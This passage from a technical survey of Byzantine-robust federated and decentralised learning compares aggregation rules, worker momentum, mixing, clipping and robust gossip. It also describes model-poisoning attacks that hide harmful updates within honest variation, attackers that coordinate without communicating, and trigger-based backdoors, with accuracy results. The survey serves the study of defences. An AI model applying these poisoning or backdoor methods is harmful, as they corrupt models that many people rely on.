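| MultiKrum, m = n − f | dn² | 0.041 to 1.33 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| Median | dn | at most 4.1 | at most 5.1 |
| Geometric median | dn + d/ε² | at most 4.1 | at most 5.1 |
| Krum | dn² | 0.98 to 5.9 | 1.2 to 6.6 |

These bounds show that the trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum, because its highest possible κ* is below Krum's lowest in both columns. They don't show whether the trimmed mean is better than MultiKrum, because the two ranges overlap. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact κ* of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem.

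Krum's coefficient stays near 1 even with a single faulty participant, because Krum returns one participant's update and ignores the rest. If 49 participants send 1 and 51 send 0, Krum returns 0, although the honest average is about one half. Averaging more updates helps. MultiKrum averages m of the n participants' updates, and when few participants are faulty, Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound on its coefficient stays flat until m reaches about 17 per cent of n, and then falls.

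The lower bound for MultiKrum uses the same method as the example with the faulty value 0.81. Of n participants, f honest ones send −1, the other honest ones send 0, and f faulty ones send a value just below 1. MultiKrum with m = n − f drops the honest participants at −1 and keeps the faulty ones. The result is twice the universal minimum distance from the honest average, so the squared error is four times as large. The proof requires n > 3f.

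The amount of computation also matters, since d may be in the billions. With 100 participants, Krum and MultiKrum must calculate 4,950 distances between whole updates. One of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithms is far slower because it looks for the tightest group of n − f updates, and with ten faulty participants among 100, there are about 17 trillion such groups.

### Errors without an attacker

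The median, the geometric median and Krum all estimate the middle of the updates, which can differ from the mean even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. An odd number of participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, as noisy estimates of a true value of 0. Adding participants brings the mean closer to 0, but the median and Krum still always return +1 or −1.

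Skewed noise causes the same problem. In another example from Karimireddy and colleagues, most values lie just above 1 and a few are much larger, giving a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The median stays too low however many participants there are. They cite evidence that such heavy-tailed noise is common in deep learning, particularly in language tasks. They think the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is closer to a symmetrical bell curve.

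The trimmed mean avoids much of this error when f is small because it discards only 2f values. With f = 0, it is the plain mean. A server that sets f high as a precaution loses this advantage, because the maximum trimming leaves only the median when the number of participants is odd.

### Small pushes over many rounds

An aggregation rule that limits the error in every round can still let training produce a bad model. Participants usually compute gradients on small random batches, so honest updates differ even when everyone's data comes from the same source. An attacker can hide a small bias in this noise and repeat it every round. The bias accumulates, while the honest participants' random errors tend to cancel over time.

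Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. All five rules above have this weakness. Suppose a fraction δ of the participants is faulty, the honest gradients have noise variance σ², and the loss is a simple bowl whose curvature is at least μ. Then, with enough participants, some problem exists on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

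δσ² / μ

More rounds of training do not remove this excess, and it grows as the bowl becomes flatter.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each participant keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average to the server in place of its latest gradient. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the formula as

mᵢ(t) = β mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) gᵢ(t)

where gᵢ(t) is the new gradient and β is between 0 and 1. If the true gradient changes slowly and the noise is independent from step to step, β = 0.9 eventually divides the noise variance by 19. The honest updates then lie about 4.4 times closer together. A push half as large as the original noise used to be easy to hide, but it is now more than twice the typical spread. The robust rule also becomes more accurate, because its error bound is κ times a smaller variance.

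Each sender's updates must be averaged across rounds before the server combines them with those of other senders. DiLoCo's outer momentum also accumulates information across rounds, but only from the combined updates. Shuffling the updates among the senders in each round would leave the combined result unchanged, so Karimireddy and colleagues' impossibility proof still applies to a server that uses a memoryless rule followed by outer momentum.

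Worker momentum also relies on stable identities. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same participants are faulty throughout, and note that no algorithm can converge if a different set may be faulty in each round. They suggest registering participants beforehand, which is harder in a network that anyone can join. Worker momentum is also difficult to use in federated averaging on phones, because a phone that the server selects only occasionally has no recent gradients to average.

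### Making honest updates more alike

Momentum reduces the noise from random batches, but it does not remove the differences between participants' data. Some methods therefore process the updates before applying a robust rule, so that those from honest participants lie closer together.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proposes bucketing to improve robust rules such as the median, which did badly when digit data was spread unevenly across participants. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of at most s updates, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Participants with rare data then share a bucket with others, so their updates look less unusual.

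However, one faulty update can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that with buckets of two, the breakdown point can fall from one half to one quarter. Suppose six of 20 participants are faulty and land in six different buckets. They control six of the ten bucket averages, which is enough to corrupt the median, although a median of all 20 individual updates could have tolerated six faulty ones.

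In nearest-neighbour mixing, the method that gives *Fixing by Mixing* its title, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, rather than averaging random groups. It then applies the robust rule. In the running example with a faulty value of 100, each honest value becomes 1.05, the faulty one becomes about 25.8, and the median is 1.05. With a faulty value of 0.81, three of the five mixed values become 0.95, so the median is 0.95 instead of the 1.0 it would be without mixing.

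Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most

κ′ = (8f / (n − f)) (κ + 1)

For Krum with ten faulty participants among 1,000, this reduces the guaranteed coefficient from about 6.1 to 0.57. With ten among 100, the coefficient is 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.75 proved for Krum alone. Wang and colleagues state that, in general, the guarantee improves only if f/n is below κ / (8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

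Mixing has nevertheless worked well with larger shares of faulty participants. Allouah and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them faulty, and very uneven data. They used worker momentum in every run and tried five attacks. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. Without faults, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent.

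| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Guessing would score about 10, so one attack made Krum useless. Each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks was highest with mixing, but mixing did not give the best result under every attack. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0 alone and 81.3 with mixing. Even the highest of these worst-case results was 19 points below training without faults. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest test accuracy at any point in training, and a server without a trustworthy test set could not tell when to stop.

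Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. A fixed limit is simple, but gradients change in size during training, so a limit that suits the first rounds may be too loose later. Adaptive clipping sets the limit in each round from the updates that arrive. For example, the server might shorten the longest update to the length of the second longest. In the running example, this reduces 100 to 1.2, so even the plain mean is 1.08.

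Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a running estimate v of the honest average:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Centred clipping gives an update within distance τ of v its full effect and treats a more distant one as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction. The server can repeat this step until v settles. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of participants. Karimireddy and colleagues also say the method is compatible with secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server.

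Wang and colleagues showed that clipping leaves a bias. Suppose the server starts at the correct value of 1.05 with τ = 0.2. The faulty update of 100 counts as 1.25 and moves the estimate to 1.09. Further steps bring it to 1.1, where the honest updates balance the faulty one's pull. When all the outliers pull in the same direction, Wang and colleagues' formula for the squared bias reduces to f / (n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a lower worst-case error, so clipping with a well-chosen radius is close to optimal against such an attack. The radius is hard to choose because its formula depends on the spread of the honest updates, which the server has to estimate.

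Engineers can compare many of these combinations with the open-source library ByzFL (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025). It includes the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, MultiKrum and centred clipping, as well as mixing, bucketing, and static and adaptive clipping. For each method, the library records the highest accuracy reached in training under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. The user chooses the attacks, so a good score does not show that a method can withstand attacks that were not tested.

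A faulty participant can still shift the result when the aggregation rule works correctly, as one of the library's code examples shows. Three honest participants send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a faulty one sends the negative of their average. The trimmed mean is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), compared with an honest average of (4, 5, 6).

### The error that remains

However well a rule works, differences between honest participants' data set a limit on what any training method can guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' guarantee gave no useful bound even for two honest nodes with losses (θ − 1)² and 2(θ − 1)². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a looser measure of heterogeneity that handles this case. They let the disagreement grow along with the average gradient:

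(1 / |H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

Here H is the set of honest participants and L_H is their average loss. G² limits how much their gradients disagree where the average gradient is zero, and B² limits how fast the disagreement grows elsewhere. For the two nodes, the variance of the gradients is (θ − 1)² and the squared average gradient is 9(θ − 1)², so G = 0 and B² = 1/9.

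Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give any guarantee unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The breakdown point is therefore one half only when B = 0. Below it, no algorithm can guarantee a final model whose squared honest gradient is smaller than

(G² / 4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The proof constructs two cases that the server cannot distinguish. One group of f participants has a loss minimised at a point z, another group of f has a loss minimised at 0, and the remaining participants have flatter losses also minimised at 0. Either group of f may be the faulty one, and the honest optimum differs between the two cases, so any model the server returns is wrong in at least one of them. G limits how far z can be from 0, and B limits how flat the remaining losses can be. Once f/n reaches the breakdown point, those losses can be so flat that z can be arbitrarily far from 0, and the error is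 unbounded.

Real aggregation rules fall well short of this theoretical limit. Allouah and colleagues showed that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule eventually reduces the squared honest gradient, averaged over the training steps, to at most κG² / (1 − κB²), provided κB² < 1. For example, with 100 participants and B² = 2, the breakdown point is one quarter.

| Faulty participants | Minimum for any algorithm | Guarantee for the trimmed mean |
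|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 G² | 0.07 G² |
| 5 | 0.016 G² | 1.19 G² |
| 10 | 0.042 G² | none |
| 20 | 0.25 G² | none |
| 25 | none possible | none |

In this case, the proof covers the trimmed mean with up to six faulty participants, while the theoretical limit is 24. With five faulty participants, the guarantee allows the remaining gradient to be larger than the typical disagreement between honest participants. The trimmed mean may do much better in practice, since these are worst-case bounds and the proof may be loose.

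In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) treat the robust rule's output as an inexact gradient. Its squared error has a fixed part, κG², and a part proportional to the squared gradient, κB²‖∇L_H‖². If κB² is below 1, the proportional error is smaller than the gradient, so updates early in training still reduce the loss. As the gradient shrinks, the fixed error dominates and progress stops.

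Faster training methods can tolerate fewer faulty participants. Gaucher and colleagues' accelerated method needs fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent, but in the worst case it tolerates a faulty share of order 1/c^1.5, compared with 1/c for gradient descent. Here c is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. If c = 100, ignoring constants, the accelerated method tolerates a faulty share of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for gradient descent.

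An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports a lower breakdown point. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine faulty ones. They combined mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the participants were faulty. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but they could only estimate G and B roughly for this task, so the result fits the formula but does not test it precisely.

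### Limited influence without exclusion

A server can try to remove bad updates completely. Wang and colleagues propose a rule based on the truncated-quadratic loss, which resembles centred clipping except that an update farther than τ from the current estimate has no effect. With τ = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 1.05, the rule excludes the faulty 100 and returns 1.05. In their tests on three image datasets, the rule was more accurate than competing rules in most cases.

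A faulty participant can still shift the result by sending an update close enough to the others to be kept. An update of 0.86, for example, falls inside the radius and gets full weight, which moves the result to about 1.01. A narrower radius would exclude that value, but it would also exclude honest participants with unusual data.

A limited error becomes lasting when it is repeated over many rounds. In the toy training model, the median and the trimmed mean both settle at 1.15 when the faulty participant sends a constant 100, as Dolev and colleagues' method did. The error can be larger with MultiKrum. If the faulty participant sends a value 0.09 below the lowest honest update each round, the shared value settles at about 0.86 instead of 1.05.

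(f, κ)-robustness limits the distance between two vectors, but it does not limit how that difference affects the model. Some attacks put all of the permitted error in the direction that best serves the attacker. A rule can also satisfy the definition without identifying any faulty participants, in which case the sender of a flawed update takes part in the next round on the same terms as everyone else.

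## Which flawed updates still get through?

A robust aggregation rule has to accept the ordinary variation between honest updates, so an attacker can get a harmful update through by keeping it within that variation. Attacks published since 2019 do this, and in tests they have greatly reduced accuracy under the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Most of these tests assume that the attacker controls at least a fifth of the participants, and researchers disagree about whether that could happen in a real system.

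### Harm inside the honest spread

Suppose the honest values for each parameter follow a bell curve. A faulty value half a standard deviation above the mean looks ordinary, since about 31 per cent of honest values are higher. If an attacker repeats this shift every round, its effect accumulates, while honest participants' errors mostly cancel out.

Comparing whole updates can favour a faulty update whose error is spread across every parameter. If a model has d parameters that vary independently with standard deviation σ, an honest update typically lies σ√d from the honest average, or 1,000σ for a million parameters. A faulty update that differs from that average by σ/2 in every parameter lies only 500σ away. Krum returns the update closest to its neighbours, so it tends to choose the faulty one.

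*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested shifts of this kind. The attackers estimated the honest mean and spread from the data on their own machines, so they did not need to see anyone else's. The largest shift that works depends on the proportion of participants who are attackers. If 24 of 50 participants are attackers and all submit the same value, that value becomes the median when two honest values lie further out on the same side. Baruch and colleagues calculated a limit of 1.75σ for this case, but they took the two honest values as a share of all 50 participants. Taking them as a share of the 26 honest participants gives a limit of about 1.4σ.

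One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a small network that reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. About a fifth of the 51 participants shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent with plain averaging, 45 per cent with a form of the trimmed mean and 66 per cent with Krum. It fell by 52 per cent with Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum to select a group of updates and then trims them. These must be relative falls, because accuracy could not drop 66 points from 59.6. The network therefore kept about 20 per cent accuracy with Krum, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5 per cent of participants were faulty.

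Plain averaging did best because it dilutes small shifts. If 24 per cent of participants shift a parameter by 1.5σ, the mean moves by only 0.36σ. But a server can't rely on plain averaging, because a single participant can skew the mean by sending an extreme value such as 100. Worker momentum is a better defence against small shifts because it reduces σ.

### Errors in the wrong direction

(f, κ)-robustness limits how far the result lies from the honest average, but training also depends on the result's direction. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta pointed out in *Fall of Empires* (2019) that the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, while the noise in honest updates remains. An error within the permitted distance can then outweigh the gradient and reverse the training step.

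In one example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two faulty ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The squared error is 0.04, or 1.5 times the honest variance. This is still within the best guarantee any rule could offer, because with two faulty participants among five, no rule can have a κ (the guaranteed upper limit on that ratio) below 2.

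Xie and colleagues proved that an attacker controlling just under half the participants can reverse the median's expected step once the gradient is small enough. With 12 faulty participants among 25, the attack works if no component of the gradient exceeds about 0.29σ. By itself, this should cause a lasting error near the optimum rather than a collapse, because the gradient grows again as the model moves away. Krum is vulnerable to identical faulty updates, which lie at zero distance from one another, so a large enough cluster of them earns a better score than any honest update.

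*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the most damaging updates. The resulting attacks substantially increased error rates under four robust methods on four real datasets. The paper also adapted two data-poisoning defences to counter these attacks. One worked well in some cases, but neither was effective enough in others.

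### Attackers that do not communicate

These attacks usually rely on compromised participants that share information and send matching updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that requirement. Each compromised participant sees only its own data and the successive models the server sends out. It uses the changes between those models to estimate roughly how much honest updates vary, so it can keep its own deviation plausible without contacting the others or knowing which rule the server uses.

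Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with earlier attacks, including PoisonedFL (2025), which adds fake participants under the attacker's control. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious. The last four columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. FLTrust is a defence in which the server computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and uses it to filter the others.

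| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Small shifts (2019) | Local model poisoning (2019) | PoisonedFL (2025) | XFED (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 86.5 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 81.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | 8.7 | not tested | 6.1 | 8.8 |

Under the XFED attack, the model trained with plain averaging did no better than guessing. Mouri and colleagues state that XFED beats earlier attacks in almost all cases, but here the 2019 local model poisoning attack did more damage to the median and slightly more to the trimmed mean. The 2019 attack had the advantage of access to the server's aggregation rule and the updates of all compromised participants.

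More elaborate defences did not always do better. On handwritten digits, the XFED attack reduced accuracy by about 12 points with the median and MultiKrum, but by 79 points with FLAME and 81 with SignGuard, two newer defences. With FLTrust, the loss was only about 7 points. However, FLTrust needs representative, trusted data on the server, and federated learning is meant to avoid keeping data there. When Mouri and colleagues made the classes in the trusted data more uneven, accuracy on a shopping dataset fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent.

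The older attacks also remain effective, especially when honest participants have different data. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) tested the attacks of Baruch and Xie with 25 faulty participants among 100. The attackers could see every honest update and tune their attack to the aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with nearly identical data distributions, the accuracy of an approximate median peaked during training at 48 per cent under the Baruch attack and 57 per cent under the Xie attack. With moderately uneven data, it peaked at 31 and 21 per cent respectively. The trimmed mean gave similar results. A filter called CAF, which needs more computation, peaked at 67 and 59 per cent on the uneven data, although training stalled under the Baruch attack.

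### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder for an operator to notice than a large fall in accuracy, because it changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy almost intact. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes artificial backdoors, which respond to a pattern someone adds to the input, from semantic ones, which respond to a natural property such as stripes behind a car. Ordinary test data reveals neither kind unless it happens to contain the trigger.

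Baruch and colleagues tried to make a model assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a class they chose. Twelve of the 51 participants were malicious, and they kept their shifts very small. The table gives the model's ordinary accuracy and the percentage of images with the square that it misclassified as the chosen class.

| Rule | Digits: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | Digits: ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10: ordinary accuracy |
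|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain mean | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

On digits, the three robust rules lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy, while the backdoor worked almost every time. They lost more on CIFAR-10, but an operator training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect. Plain averaging again diluted the attack, but a stronger attack on digits succeeded every time and left ordinary accuracy at 95.6 per cent.

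In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Ziteng Sun and colleagues found that limiting the length of each update and adding a little noise could suppress backdoors without hurting ordinary performance. In *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Hongyi Wang and colleagues responded with backdoors for unusual inputs that honest participants are unlikely to hold. The findings are compatible because limiting length weakens each malicious update, but little in training counteracts the backdoor if no honest participant has similar examples. A defence that blocked all learning from such rare examples would also stop the model from learning what only a few honest participants know.

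### The dispute over production systems

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the literature greatly exaggerates the danger to large production systems from attacks that reduce general accuracy. Their conclusions do not cover backdoors. Earlier papers on accuracy attacks typically assumed 50 to 100 participants, with 20 to 50 per cent compromised and everyone taking part in every round. A production system on phones may have thousands to billions of participants and select only a small fraction each round. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25 per cent.

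Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker on such systems could realistically control the updates of at most 0.01 per cent of participants, or corrupt the data of at most 0.1 per cent. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks. The researchers estimate that a device costs about $25, so even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before any engineering work. They add that someone who secretly controlled that many phones could make money more directly through fraud or stolen passwords.

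The paper tested these shares with plain averaging on three datasets, with between 1,000 and 34,000 participants. When 0.01 per cent of participants sent arbitrary updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on the shopping data. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the handwriting data, with a loss of 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results.

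Plain averaging survives in these tests because most rounds include no attacker. In a round of 50 participants with 0.01 per cent compromised, the chance of selecting at least one attacker is about 1 in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues say production rounds can have up to 5,000 participants; at that size, the chance is about 39 per cent. They acknowledge that a single arbitrary update can stop a plainly averaged model from learning any further. They also score each run by its highest accuracy during training, which may come from before the first attacker took part. Their case for plain averaging is therefore weak when rounds are large.

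The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding, or clipping with a fixed limit, needs about as much computation as plain averaging. With up to 1 per cent of participants compromised, norm-bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean each lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent compromised, norm-bounding lost less than 5 per cent and the other two lost nothing. At 10 per cent compromised, the trimmed mean did worse than norm-bounding on handwriting data, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee.

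### Bad data and arbitrary updates

Shejwalkar and colleagues allow ten times as many attackers for data poisoning because it doesn't require control of a device's software. They expect each of these attackers to do less harm. For example, the function max(x, y) has a slope of 0 or 1 with respect to x, so no choice of data can make a participant compute a slope of 50, but an attacker who controls the device can send 50 anyway.

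The poisoned datasets contained only mislabelled examples, and the damage grew with the number of examples, so limiting how much data each participant may use was an effective defence. On handwriting and CIFAR-10, attackers making up 1 per cent of participants had a negligible effect under plain averaging, even when they had 1,000 times as much data as an average honest participant.

These results need not contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof that bad data can be as harmful as arbitrary messages. The proof covers convex losses and an attacker who can choose the most damaging dataset, while the experiments used deep networks and mislabelled examples. A more carefully designed dataset might do more harm than the mislabelled examples did.

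### Where the low shares do not hold

Mouri and colleagues reject the view that plain averaging can protect real systems. They argue that malware could spread through malicious apps or compromised software updates, and that infected phones could coordinate without a central server. Having no server would remove part of the cost that Shejwalkar and colleagues described, but Mouri and colleagues do not estimate how many phones such malware could infect unnoticed. Their simulation of 50,000 devices assumed that 20 per cent were malicious. On digits, 5 per cent was enough to break several newer defences, but this is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for arbitrary updates. XFED therefore shows what an attacker could do with many devices, but not that an attacker could obtain them.

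Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator can stop attackers from registering fake accounts in bulk. If the operator cannot verify accounts, the number of real phones in the network does not limit the attacker's share of participants. PoisonedFL depends on fake participants.

Such low shares are also impossible when a few large institutions train together, because one faulty hospital among ten is 10 per cent of the network, and it usually takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider break-ins unlikely in this setting because the institutions have contracts and professionally maintained systems. They therefore studied only data poisoning here, and report that it was completely ineffective even against plain averaging. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated attacks on several institutions are unrealistic, and that breaching several secure networks is extremely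 difficult. Yet most of their experiments model institutions, and the CIFAR-10 results above assume that ten of 50 institutions are compromised.

An institution can also send flawed updates without a break-in. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, point out that when rewards, rankings or access depend on shared metrics, participants have an incentive to improve their scores even if the model gets worse. Flawed updates can also be accidental. A bug in an app release could affect far more than 0.1 per cent of devices, because it can spread without anyone paying to compromise phones.

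### When the server cannot see the updates

Robust rules compare individual updates, but an individual update can reveal private data. Touat and colleagues cite attacks that determine whether a model's training data included a particular record, and others that reconstruct training examples from gradients. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In the five-number example, it could recover the total of 104.2, but not the 100 that one participant sent. It could not compute a median, the distance between two updates or the length of one. Kim and colleagues warn that privacy tools can therefore make harmful manipulation harder to detect.

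Differential privacy can also conflict with robustness. It adds random noise so that the output depends very little on any one participant's data. If participants add the noise before they send their updates, honest updates spread further apart. If the noise has nine times the variance of the original updates, the total variance becomes ten times as large, and so does the bound on a robust rule's squared error.

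Some systems compromise between hiding individual updates and filtering out faulty ones. Touat and colleagues describe SHARE, which securely adds up the updates in random groups and then applies a robust rule to the group averages. Like bucketing, this lets one faulty update corrupt its whole group, and the server still sees the group averages. EIFFeL checks hidden updates before adding them, but Touat and colleagues note that its checks are heuristic and are not a formally robust rule.

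### A median from yes-or-no answers

Touat and colleagues' own system, Giskard, finds an approximate median without a server and without revealing any participant's update. It does so by counting. For each parameter, the participants repeat these steps:

- Everyone receives the same threshold and answers 1 if their value is at or below it, or 0 if it is above.
- Each participant splits the answer into secret shares, which are useless in small numbers, and sends them to the members of a small committee.
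- The committee checks that each hidden answer is 0 or 1, replaces invalid answers with 0 and adds up the shares.
- Committees pass their hidden totals up a tree to a top committee, which adds random noise and reveals only the noisy total.
- If more than half the answers are 1, the next threshold is lower. Otherwise it is higher.

For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, a search between −2 and 2 without noise uses the thresholds 0, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and gets counts of 0, 2, 4, 4 and 3. These five questions place the median between 1 and 1.125, and further questions bring the estimate closer to 1.1. The participant with 100 has no more influence than anyone else, since a false answer can change each count by at most one.

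Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of all participants to be faulty. Random selection then makes it very likely that less than a quarter of each committee is faulty too. Before privacy noise, the result for each parameter is guaranteed to lie within √κ₀ honest standard deviations of the honest mean, plus half the search precision, where

κ₀ = (n − f) / (⌈n/2⌉ − f)

With 24 faulty participants among 100, the limit is about 1.7 standard deviations. Giskard hides the updates but inherits the median's weakness to small shifts.

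Adding noise after the count reduces accuracy much less than adding it to every update. Touat and colleagues simulated both methods without encryption, using 11,850 participants, of whom 24 per cent were faulty. Under Xie and colleagues' attack, Giskard's method, which adds noise after the count, reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on handwriting. With noise on each update, CAF reached 16 per cent and the median about 10 per cent. The comparison used a very weak privacy setting, ε = 100 (smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy).

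Touat and colleagues calculated that, in a ten-step search with 10 per cent of participants faulty, the busiest participant would send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 participants and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Generating the privacy noise accounts for 89.5 per cent of the larger figure. A single committee serving the whole network would require 722 times as much communication for a million participants if 1 per cent are faulty. These figures are for one parameter, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With a million participants and a million parameters, the busiest participant would have to handle about two million terabytes in every training round.

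## How far does a flawed update travel between peers?

In a network without a server, honest nodes pass on a faulty neighbour's error, so it reaches nodes that had no contact with the faulty one. Robust gossip methods limit this spread, but their guarantees depend on both how many nodes are faulty and how the honest nodes are connected.

### Errors that honest nodes pass on

Under plain gossip, a faulty neighbour can move a node to any value, just as a faulty participant can move a server's plain average. Suppose a node holds 1.0, two honest neighbours send 1.1 and 1.2, and a faulty neighbour sends 4.7. If the node averages all four values equally, it moves to 2.0.

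Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how a faulty node can shift the value of a node several links away. Each honest node on the path averages the error with other values, which divides the error by the number of values averaged. The faulty node can compensate by multiplying its error by all those numbers in advance. In a chain where each node averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, the faulty node needs an error of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to shift the value of a node three links away by 1.

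Suppose all the honest nodes in such a chain hold 1.0, and a faulty node at one end sends 28 once and 1.0 from then on. The table shows how far each honest node's value is above 1.0.

| After exchange | One link away | Two links away | Three links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The error shrinks with distance but has no upper limit, because the faulty node can send any number. If it sends 28 in every round, the honest nodes' values keep rising towards 28 unless training pulls them back. Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that a single path joins the two nodes and that the error does not change the gradients along the way. Extra paths would deliver more of the error.

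After the first exchange, the honest node next to the faulty one has a badly wrong model, so its other neighbour cannot block the error without ignoring an honest node.

### Adding up differences

Plain gossip moves a node by the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours. The robust gossip of Gaucher and colleagues keeps this form but replaces the plain sum with a robust function F:

θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) − η F(wᵢⱼ, θᵢ(t) − θⱼ(t), for all neighbours j)

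If a node instead takes a robust average of its neighbours' models, the result may be biased in a sparse network. Its neighbours may be unlike the network as a whole, so even a perfect average of their models can be far from the average of all honest nodes. Using the differences between the node's model and its neighbours' models avoids this bias when weights are symmetric, because any two honest neighbours then move towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves their average unchanged.

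Their practical choice of F clips long differences. Let b be the largest total weight that faulty neighbours can have around any honest node. With edge weights of 1, b is simply a number of neighbours. Each node finds its 2b-th longest difference, shortens any longer ones to that length, and adds them all up:

F = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) · min(1, τᵢ / ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖)

Here τᵢ is the clipping length. For unequal weights, it is the largest length for which the differences of that length or longer have a total weight of at least 2b.

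In the running example, four honest nodes hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a faulty node sends 100 to all of them. Suppose all the nodes are neighbours, with edge weights of 1, b = 1 and η = 1/4. The node at 0.9 is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 below its honest neighbours and 99.1 below the faulty one. Its second-longest difference is 0.3, so it counts the 99.1 as 0.3. The four differences then add up to 0.9, and the node moves up by a quarter of that, or 0.225.

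| Starting value | Clipping length | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.125 | 1.119 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.119 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.119 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.125 | 1.119 |

The nodes then stay at 1.119, because once the honest nodes agree, the second-longest difference is zero and the faulty node has no further influence. The fault has still moved them 0.069 above the honest average of 1.05.

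To cover every possible attack, Gaucher and colleagues define (b, ρ)-robust summation. Let zⱼ be the node's difference from neighbour j. F has this property if

‖F − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb Σ_{j∈S} wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

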